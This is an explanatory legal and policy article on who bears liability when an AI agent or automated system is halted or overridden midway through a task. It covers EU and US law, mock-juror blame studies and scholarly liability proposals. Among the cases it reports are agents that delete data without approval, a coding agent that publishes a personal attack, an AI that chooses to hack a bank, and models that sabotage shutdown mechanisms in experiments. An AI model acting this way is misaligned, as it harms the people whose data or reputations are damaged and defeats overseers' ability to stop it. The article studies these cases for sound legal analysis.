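Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as water supply, and a year later to AI safety components in products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the safety components. Under that proposal, neither duty would bind a water company in 2026.

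These rules would not cover most of the software agents that have deleted people's data, because managing files or email is not on the high-risk list.

Suppose both duties do apply to a water company whose AI system controls pumps and valves. The system raises the pressure in one district while closing valves in another. An operator sees strange readings and has to decide whether to press stop. A pipe bursts and floods a family's house.

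| What went wrong | Duty breached under the AI Act | Who would probably have to pay the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator pressed stop, but the button did not work | The provider's | The provider |
| The button worked but left the pumps at a dangerous pressure | The provider's | The provider, even if the operator pressed it too soon |
| The operator carelessly used a well-designed stop on a system that was working properly | Probably none | The water company |
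| The operator recognised the danger and let the system run | The water company's | The water company, and also the provider if the system was defective |

The last column depends on other laws because the AI Act does not give the family a right to compensation. Authorities can fine a company for breaching the Act or make the company correct the system, but neither would pay for the family's floor. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025.

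A breach of the AI Act can still help the family win. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A stop that leaves pumps in a dangerous state would be a good example of such a breach. The provider could try to rebut the presumption, and the family would still have to establish that the defect caused the flood, though another presumption might help.

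That directive does not make the water company liable merely for using the system. The family would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of carelessness. Ignoring the duty to suspend use would be strong evidence of carelessness. The company could answer that stopping was also dangerous, since the article requires deployers to suspend use without specifying how to do so when a system is halfway through a task.

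Perez points out that the stop requirement also leaves open who is accountable if no one acts in time. A legislature can require a stop button on every system of a certain type, but it can't decide in advance whether a particular person should have pressed it. That depends on what the person could see, how long they had and what would have happened if they had waited.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal statute that settles who is responsible when an AI system's action is interrupted midway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet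 no one could be liable under current law".

By 10 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan had released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

In a case like Hugging Face's, the senators' bill would focus the dispute on OpenAI's decision to test its models with reduced safeguards. Under Trahan's approach, OpenAI's precautions would not affect whether it was liable. Arguments about an interruption could continue under either proposal, because American courts let even manufacturers that are liable without fault argue that someone else's later act was a superseding cause. If Congress wanted developers to pay regardless of who stopped the system, a federal law would have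 to exclude that argument expressly.

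## Experiments on how people assign blame

If a claim over an interrupted AI system reaches trial in America, a jury will usually decide whether the interruption was a superseding cause and what percentage of the fault each party bears. The judge's instructions on the law use words such as "foreseeable" and "extraordinary", which leave jurors plenty of room to apply their own sense of who caused what. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury, but they often call causation a matter of common sense. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies described different situations to participants.

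### A harmful override and a missed one

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) studied cars with shared control in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either one could be a person or the car's software.

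In some versions the primary driver was on a safe course, and the secondary driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In others the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. The table shows the average of the two ratings in the first experiment, which had 786 participants. The figures come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper.

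| What happened | Person | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car was driving safely, and the person swerved into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| The person was driving safely, and the car swerved into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| The car was heading for the pedestrian, and the person did nothing | 73 | 57 |
| The person was heading for the pedestrian, and the car did nothing | 78 | 53 |

After a harmful override, participants put most of the blame on whoever had made it, and it made little difference whether that was a person or software. When the person and the software had both failed, participants blamed the person more.

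The second experiment helps to explain the gap. The average rating was 76 whether a person or software was driving alone and failed to swerve. When the two shared control, the software's rating fell to 60 or 49, depending on which of them was the primary driver, while the person's stayed above 70. Participants therefore blamed software less only when a human could also have prevented the death.

Awad and Levine expect juries "to absolve the car manufacturer of blame" when both drivers fail. Their own later experiments suggest a milder effect. The scores for the person and the machine differed by about 17 points in the first two experiments. The gap fell to 11 among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and to less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of article. The machine's side still scored about 66 in that last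 sample, so those readers were far from absolving it.

### Blame for having a stop button

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people also blame a human more when that human merely had the option to take control. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes in partly automated cars, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. Operators seem to absorb blame, as Elish's term "liability sponge" describes, even when people can see that the operator had little chance of avoiding the crash.

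People may hold someone responsible even if that person had no control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held the occupants of driverless cars responsible because they expected occupants to foresee the consequences of using such a car. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, participants gave a passenger in a fully automated car a score of about 30 for a death the passenger could not have prevented.

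This works against the boiler firm's employee, who had the only stop button. It also means a developer could shift some blame onto users by adding a control that few of them could use in time. The employee's lawyer would therefore need to show the jury what the employee knew and how long she had to act.

### Who chose to rob the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested people's judgments about an AI agent that commits a crime. In its scenario, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

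Participants in Britain and the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They used the same scale to estimate how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the other four had about 160 each, divided among two or three versions of the story.

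In the first experiment, the AI scored higher than Brown for causation (80 to 42), blame (78 to 45), and foreseeability (68 to 38). About a quarter of participants' written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned rule-breaking.

Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided. In one version Brown told the AI to break into the bank, and in another the AI chose both the goal and the method. In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

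| Who decided and who acted | Causation: Brown | Causation: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hack and Brown carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
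| The AI tells Brown to make money and he chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

People usually see the act closest in time to a harm as its main cause. But when Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him as a greater cause than the AI, even though the AI acted last. In earlier research where one human ordered another to act, people rated the one who carried out the order as the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the results differ because a human can refuse an order, whereas participants may have seen the AI as a tool under Brown's control.

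The results with the roles swapped support that explanation. The AI scored 47 for blame when it hacked on Brown's orders, and Brown scored 87 when he hacked on the AI's orders, so following orders excused the AI much more than it excused Brown.

Autonomy affected the ratings only up to a point. They were nearly the same whether the AI chose only the method or also chose the goal. Once the AI had decided to commit a crime, participants seem not to have cared how much else it had decided.

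Participants also did not simply apply the "but for" test. When Brown ordered the hack, they rated the loss about as unlikely to have happened without him (24) as without the AI (22), but they gave him 40 points more blame than the AI. A lawyer who proves only that an interruption was a factual cause has therefore done little to persuade a jury that the interrupter is to blame.

### Adding the developer

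The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors, and Brown then ordered the hack. Brown scored 88 for blame, the company 78 and the AI 49. In the other version, the company had not tested the AI enough, and the AI chose to hack. The company scored 82, the AI 68 and Brown 36.

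Participants rated the developer that had seen the danger in its tests as better able to foresee the harm (81) than the one that had skimped on testing (62), but they blamed the two about equally. A developer should therefore not expect leniency from a jury for having avoided finding out what its system could do.

The version with too little testing also includes the closest case in these experiments to a failure to interrupt. Brown left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously and said that doing so might have caught the hack in time. People still gave him less blame than the 50 he received in the earlier experiment, which had no developer and no shopping trip. Because Carro and Lagnado added both at once, their results don't show whether the trip made people blame him more. Presumably it did, but the developer's negligence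 reduced his blame by a larger amount.

The last experiment split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool scored 78 for causation and the model 69, so here the component closer in time to the harm did get the higher rating. Brown's score dropped to 25, half of what it had been when the AI was described as one system.

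### Why the results conflict

Several studies have found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers, which seems to contradict Awad and Levine's result. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found this in simple, novel and complex driving situations, though participants judged mistakes in simple situations more harshly. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports more blame for automated cars in five of six scenarios. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) found the same among 2,647 participants who received no details of the accident.

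*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compared driving with air traffic control. According to Carro and Lagnado, this study too found that people blamed human drivers less than automated systems.

Edmond Awad is an author of most of these papers, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from rival schools of researchers. When studies found more blame for the machine, they generally compared an automated car with one driven by a human. Awad and Levine found their gap when a human and a machine shared control of one car and both failed. Someone can think that a self-driving car should do better than a human driver and also that a person sitting behind the wheel should have stopped it.

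Blame also depends on the kind of wrong. In Awad and Levine's study, software failed to avoid a pedestrian, while in Carro and Lagnado's, an AI decided to rob a bank. People readily blame a machine for a decision they would call a crime in a human, but find it easier to overlook software that missed something when they can blame a careless human.

Shared control is usually the relevant comparison for an interruption, because the interrupter and the system both acted on the same task. But if the system chose a plainly forbidden step before anyone intervened, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the database, Carro and Lagnado's results are probably the better guide.

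### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so the scores are not percentages of fault. In the version where the AI chose to hack and the developer had tested too little, the three scores add up to 187. Scaling them to 100 would give the developer 44 per cent, the AI 37 and Brown 19, but no participant made that division. A court using these figures would also have to decide what to do with the AI's 37 per cent.

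In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave participants a task closer to a jury's. They taught 199 Americans a simplified test for legal fault, made up of carelessness, "but for" causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four cases, dividing 100 per cent of the fault in each. The victim had lost $100,000 in every case.

In one case, the owner of an online electronics shop shared a server with a restaurant owner and ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner asked an AI software agent to fix his slow website. The agent found the server full and deleted old orders without asking, and most of them belonged to the shop. Participants assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in 37 per cent of the responses to this case. One participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault and put no separate blame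 on the company that developed and deployed it, because the company was not directly involved in the deletion.

The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the blame again. In another case, three participants had each initially assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation if everyone pays |
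| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| One increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| One moved fault from the company to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Across all the cases, 97 responses had blamed the AI, and in 71 of them (73 per cent) some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure overstates the problem because it includes people who merely raised everyone else's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the figure was 27 per cent. Even so, a victim who had used the agent or failed to stop it should worry about where jurors will put blame they would have liked to put on the AI.

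Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their findings of fault to reach the result they want. Some participants were told of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is 50 per cent at fault. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who were not told of such a rule. One person reduced the victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49 but otherwise gave the same reasons as before. The researchers did not test a finding of superseding cause, which has an even sharper effect.

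These participants received legal instructions, unlike those in the studies by Awad and Levine and by Carro and Lagnado. But they still worked alone, online, from a paragraph of settled facts, and all had university degrees. Real jurors hear witnesses, watch video and argue with one another before they reach a verdict. They also have to decide for themselves the facts that the written stories supply. For example, Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had made its decision autonomously, which a developer and a user would dispute at trial.

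### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which someone interrupts an AI agent partway through a task and the interruption contributes to the harm. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants on harms to which a human and a machine had contributed independently, whereas an interrupter reacts to what the machine has just done.

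The existing results don't clearly predict how much people would blame the boiler firm's employee. She acted last and had control, both of which tend to increase blame. Awad and Levine's participants judged a harmful override harshly, but their human driver had taken over from a car that was driving safely, while the employee thought she was saving the company's records. Stojilović and colleagues found that blame depended heavily on intention and on the effort made to prevent the accident, and both would help her.

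A useful experiment would keep the loss the same and vary how it came about. The employee would either halt the agent, with the halt destroying the records, override it with a bad instruction that destroys them, or let it run until its own error does. Each of these scenarios would be presented with and without a statement that her screen had displayed a warning of the danger, and with and without a statement that the developer had found the fault in testing and released the agent anyway. The resulting twelve versions would require at least 1,200 participants, based on the minimum of 100 per version that Awad and Levine used.

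Participants would divide the fault among the developer, the firm and the employee, and say separately whether the employee's act should relieve the developer of all responsibility. Some of them should then receive a judge's instruction on superseding cause and discuss the case in groups. To tell whether people were reacting to the interruption or to the AI, the researchers would also need to repeat all twelve versions with a human contractor doing the agent's work, which would double the number of participants.

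## Proposals for dividing liability

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide how much of the loss should fall on the developer, the boiler firm and the employee who pressed stop halfway through the move of the firm's records.

### Negligence law with a few changes

Herbosch thinks existing tort law can handle AI agents if courts and legislatures make targeted changes. He does not see the agents' unpredictability as an obstacle, since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. He also values negligence law for its incentives. It can require care from both the developer and the deployer, and more care from a deployer that knows more about the agent.

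Herbosch uses a test named after Judge Learned Hand to decide which precautions a party should have taken. The test compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could have moved the deletion to the end of the task for $2,000 of programming. It expects to sell 500 migrations, one in a hundred customers will stop the agent at the dangerous moment, and each such stop will cost $100,000. The change would prevent $500,000 of losses, so the developer was careless not to make it. The firm could also have taken a cheap precaution by telling its staff when not to press stop, but only if the developer had explained this to the firm.

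Herbosch doubts that a deployer's negligence will often free a developer from liability, because tort law can also hold a defendant liable for making someone else's negligence possible. He adds that freeing developers would encourage them to build agents that draw attention to users' mistakes instead of agents that do less harm.

The biggest difficulty with this approach is proving what caused a loss, because even a carefully built agent makes mistakes. If proper testing would have cut an agent's chance of losing a customer's data from 10 per cent to 7, it would have prevented three in ten of those losses, so no single customer could show that it would probably have prevented theirs. Herbosch compares this to medical negligence, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A court that did the same here could award 30 per cent of the loss. The boiler firm doesn't need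 such a rule, since the order of the steps plainly contributed to its loss, but a customer whose agent chooses a new order every time might need one.

Herbosch is confident that harms from AI systems are foreseeable partly because the systems are limited to specific tasks, and he accepts that more autonomous ones could cause kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. His premise is weaker now that a single agent may write code, send email and spend money in one session. But the risks of each ability are still familiar, and a developer can consider them when deciding what the agent is allowed to do.

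### Where the agent left its task

Yao proposes that courts identify the point at which an agent's actions departed from the task a person had authorised. The court would classify each harmful step separately and apply the rules for the human relationship that step most resembles.

| How the step came about | Closest human relationship | Who would usually be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person controlled the system step by step | A person using a tool | The maker, if the tool was defective or lacked a proper warning |
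| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | A client and an independent contractor | Whoever let the agent use risky means without approval |
| The agent gave advice and a person followed it | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, unless the system hid how uncertain its advice was |
| The agent replaced the person's goal with another | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, even without proof of carelessness |

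In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. Yao treats the original instruction as hiring a contractor and writing the attack as closer to abandoning the job. Publishing it without approval raises the contractor question again, because the developer could have required a review first.

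The approach protects users from paying for choices they neither made nor approved, without making developers pay for everything an agent does. But the boiler firm's agent stayed within its task. It deleted the originals to free up space for a migration the firm had ordered, which puts the deletion in the contractor category. Yao would still fault the developer for letting the agent take an irreversible step without asking. Ordinary clean-up code then erased the temporary file when the session ended, which looks like a defect in a tool.

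A test of whether the agent departed from its instructions is little help in judging a person who interrupts an agent that is following them. Yao could answer that the log also covers human decisions. Yao treats a user's choice to turn off an agent's approval requests as a new stage of the interaction, and a court could treat a halt the same way. The court would then have to judge the halt under the ordinary law of causation, with better evidence of what the employee had seen.

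Yao acknowledges that nobody has compared the framework with the results of real cases, and that people may get used to approval requests and stop reading them. If the boiler agent had asked for permission 40 times before step four, the employee's last click would be weak evidence that they had read the request.

### What the user could see

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) trace responsibility through the system's design. They would examine evidence that a claimant can usually obtain from the developer: what the agent was built to pursue, what risks it could predict, and what safeguards it had. These stand in for the intention, foresight and care that a court would look for in a person. The court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies and AI agents involved, and weight each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it matters for liability. Because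 an AI agent cannot be liable, its part in the diagram only helps to show which person or company was at fault.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. Without telling the user, the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's failure to intervene cannot be a superseding cause if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what was happening, because the user's ignorance was a foreseeable result of that design. A user who deliberately told the agent to bypass access restrictions would bear much of the liability, though the developer might still share it if its safeguards were weak.

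The same reasoning can apply to someone who intervenes without knowing enough. If the boiler agent's log recorded that the temporary file was the only complete copy, but the screen showed just an empty database, the developer had the fact the employee needed and did not display it. Her link would be light and the developer's heavy. A clear warning on the screen would make her link heavier, but the developer's would stay substantial, because product law does not accept a warning in place of a reasonably available safer design.

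Critics could object that "heavy" and "light" merely restate the decision a jury has to make. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the judge or jury must do the weighing, but say that their method organises the evidence. A more serious problem is that if a log of predicted risks can be used against a developer, the developer has a reason to build an agent that records none. Mukherjee and Chang's partial answer is that the law also holds sellers responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

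Their approach still depends on fault. The developer is not liable, and the victim bears the loss, if the safeguards were sound and neither reasonable testing nor the agent's own predictions would have revealed the danger.

### Paying first and arguing later

Strict liability would close that gap by making the developer pay without proof of carelessness. David Vladeck, whom Yao cites, argues that it may be the only stable way to allocate liability for advanced AI systems. Herbosch also favours it for developers in principle, though he doesn't think current law goes that far. A patient whose doctor uses an AI tool, or a cyclist hit by a self-driving car, may not know AI is involved and can do little to avoid the harm. The developer can compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to consider how widely to sell a risky product,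 whereas under negligence law it is liable only if it was careless.

The landlord whose boilers had to be inspected again would benefit most. If his recoverable loss was $90,000, he could collect all of it from the developer without hiring an expert to criticise the order of the steps. The developer could then claim a contribution from the boiler firm, recovering $30,000 if a court held the firm responsible for a third of the loss, and nothing if the employee had acted reasonably.

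The firm's own claim is different because it chose the agent. Herbosch would reduce the developer's liability according to the deployer's responsibility, except where the harm came from the deployer's informed and voluntary decision. He wants deployers' duty to vary with what they know, so he would not make them strictly liable. For a simple tool with well-explained limits, that duty could come close to strict liability.

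Under this system, the two companies still dispute the interruption when the developer seeks a contribution from the other, and they may spend as much on lawyers as before. But by then the landlord has his money, and the only parties still arguing are the ones with the records and contracts.

Another objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its product does but could not charge for all the good it does. A safer self-driving car protects other road users who never pay for it, so full liability might keep a useful product off the market. Herbosch suggests covering part of the harm through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. That would be hard to justify for the boiler agent, since the firm that saves time by using it also pays for it.

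On the original facts, all four approaches would make the developer pay most of the landlord's loss. Their results differ more if the screen warned the employee or if the log is missing.

| Approach | The screen clearly warned the employee | No log survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence law, as Herbosch applies it | The firm's share rises | The landlord may be unable to prove who was careless |
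| Yao's test | The firm takes a share, but the developer still answers for deleting without approval | The court can assume the worst about whoever controlled the log |
| Mukherjee and Chang's diagram | The developer and the firm share the loss | Design documents and test reports have to fill the gap |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer pays the landlord and recovers more from the firm | The developer pays the landlord but may struggle to recover anything |

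Strict liability for harm to outsiders, combined with Mukherjee and Chang's rule about what the user could see, seems the best arrangement. The developer pays the landlord promptly and can shift part of the cost to the firm only if the developer gave the employee enough information to make a sensible decision.

### Who may stop the system

Perez is more concerned with what the law should arrange before anything goes wrong than with who pays. He argues that a stop button is useless unless the law also settles who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts.

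In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, though it disagreed with the government about whether a known way around the safeguards was a good enough reason to stop the models. If the boiler firm's agent had been running on Fable 5 and had just finished step four, the withdrawal could have ended its session and destroyed the records without anyone at the firm stopping it. A developer therefore has to design for interruptions from outside the customer's business as well as interruptions by worried employees.

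Perez also studied about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models from different companies classified each incident independently, using rules he had set in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of these, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing.

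| Incidents in which a possible stop was missing | Legal authority was missing | Technology was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Autonomous systems only (also counted above) | 5 | 30 |

For autonomous systems, the main obstacle is technology, although the overall result suggests it is the law. Only six of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology were software agents like the boiler firm's. Most of the others were vehicles and robots.

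Perez's classification rules affect the result too. He counted deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as lacking legal authority, though he recorded that nobody could reliably screen such material in advance. A reader who gave more weight to that technical limit would classify many cases as technical instead. He has no figure for how often the two models gave the same answer on whether the missing element was legal or technical. Their answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. When he rechecked 24 cases on which the models' answers matched, he changed five. He chose those cases because they were hard, so the error rate in the whole collection is probably lower, but matching answers from two models don't guarantee a correct one.

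The database contains reported incidents, most of them harmful, so it can't show how often people quietly stop AI systems in time. These totals also don't show how often a stop made matters worse.

His survey of the law, which is easier to check, covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and of those, only the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, when the system may start again or what to preserve, and a rule about what to preserve would have saved the boiler firm's records.

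Perez proposes that the law require a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, give public authorities emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and guarantee regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence. He also wants backup arrangements for when a stop fails. The controls have to be outside the model, because a model may not obey an instruction to shut down. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Such resistance appeared in only two of the 1,213 incident reports, one of which involved a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

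These duties would not divide the landlord's loss, and a small developer could reasonably object to building several stops into a program that moves customer records. Matching the duty to the danger would answer that objection. For the boiler agent, the duty might only require keeping the temporary file until someone confirms that the migration worked.

### What would make someone press stop

Liability also affects whether people interrupt at all. A business might lose $200,000 if a faulty agent keeps running, and $20,000 if it halts a healthy one. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is faulty is greater than one in eleven, the point at which the expected saving and the expected cost are both about $18,200.

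An onlooker who must pay for every mistaken halt, but owes nothing for not acting, has a financial reason never to halt an agent, even one that is probably faulty. If onlookers never had to pay, someone could halt an agent with only a 1% chance of being faulty, which would save an expected $2,000 and cost an expected $19,800.

One compromise is to protect anyone who acts reasonably in an apparent emergency. Courts already take emergencies into account when deciding whether someone was negligent. American states go further with "Good Samaritan" laws, which generally protect volunteers who help injured people from claims of ordinary, but not extreme, carelessness. Most of these laws would not cover someone who stops a piece of software, but a legislature could write a similar rule for anyone who halts an AI system because they reasonably believe it is causing serious harm.

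The boiler firm's employee would qualify for the protection, since she saw an empty database and had no sign that a copy existed. She would not qualify if she had ignored a clear warning that stopping would erase the only copy. The operators who drove Tesla's robotaxis into a fence and a barricade would not qualify either, because nothing forced them to hurry. The protection should be narrower for an override than for a halt. Someone who replaces the system's command needs reason both to distrust the old command and to think the new one is better.

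This immunity would remove the penalty for a sensible halt, but it would not give bystanders a reason to act. Perez notes that two of the riders who passed the man trapped on the Massachusetts escalator pulled at him briefly and moved on without pressing the marked stop button. Fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain this, so immunity would probably not have saved him. People also need to notice the control and believe they are allowed to use it.

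Because employers normally pay for their employees' mistakes, employees are more likely to fear losing their jobs than paying damages. A firm that wants its staff to stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously should promise not to punish them for a reasonable false alarm. It can also assign someone to watch the agent, which removes the advantage of doing nothing because that person's inaction could then be a breach of duty.

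Protecting the interrupter does not settle who compensates the person harmed by a reasonable halt. If the employee and her firm were both careful, the landlord can recover only from the developer. Making the developer liable for an unsafe stop is fair, because the developer controls how much harm a mistaken halt causes. It might respond by hiding the stop button or making it hard to press, so it should also have a duty, like the one Perez proposes, to provide a stop that people can use.

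The developer could also make the stop safer. If the agent paused with every file intact, a false alarm might cost $500 in lost time instead of $20,000. Stopping the agent would then be worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 400 were real, and the firm could tell its staff to press stop whenever the agent worried them.
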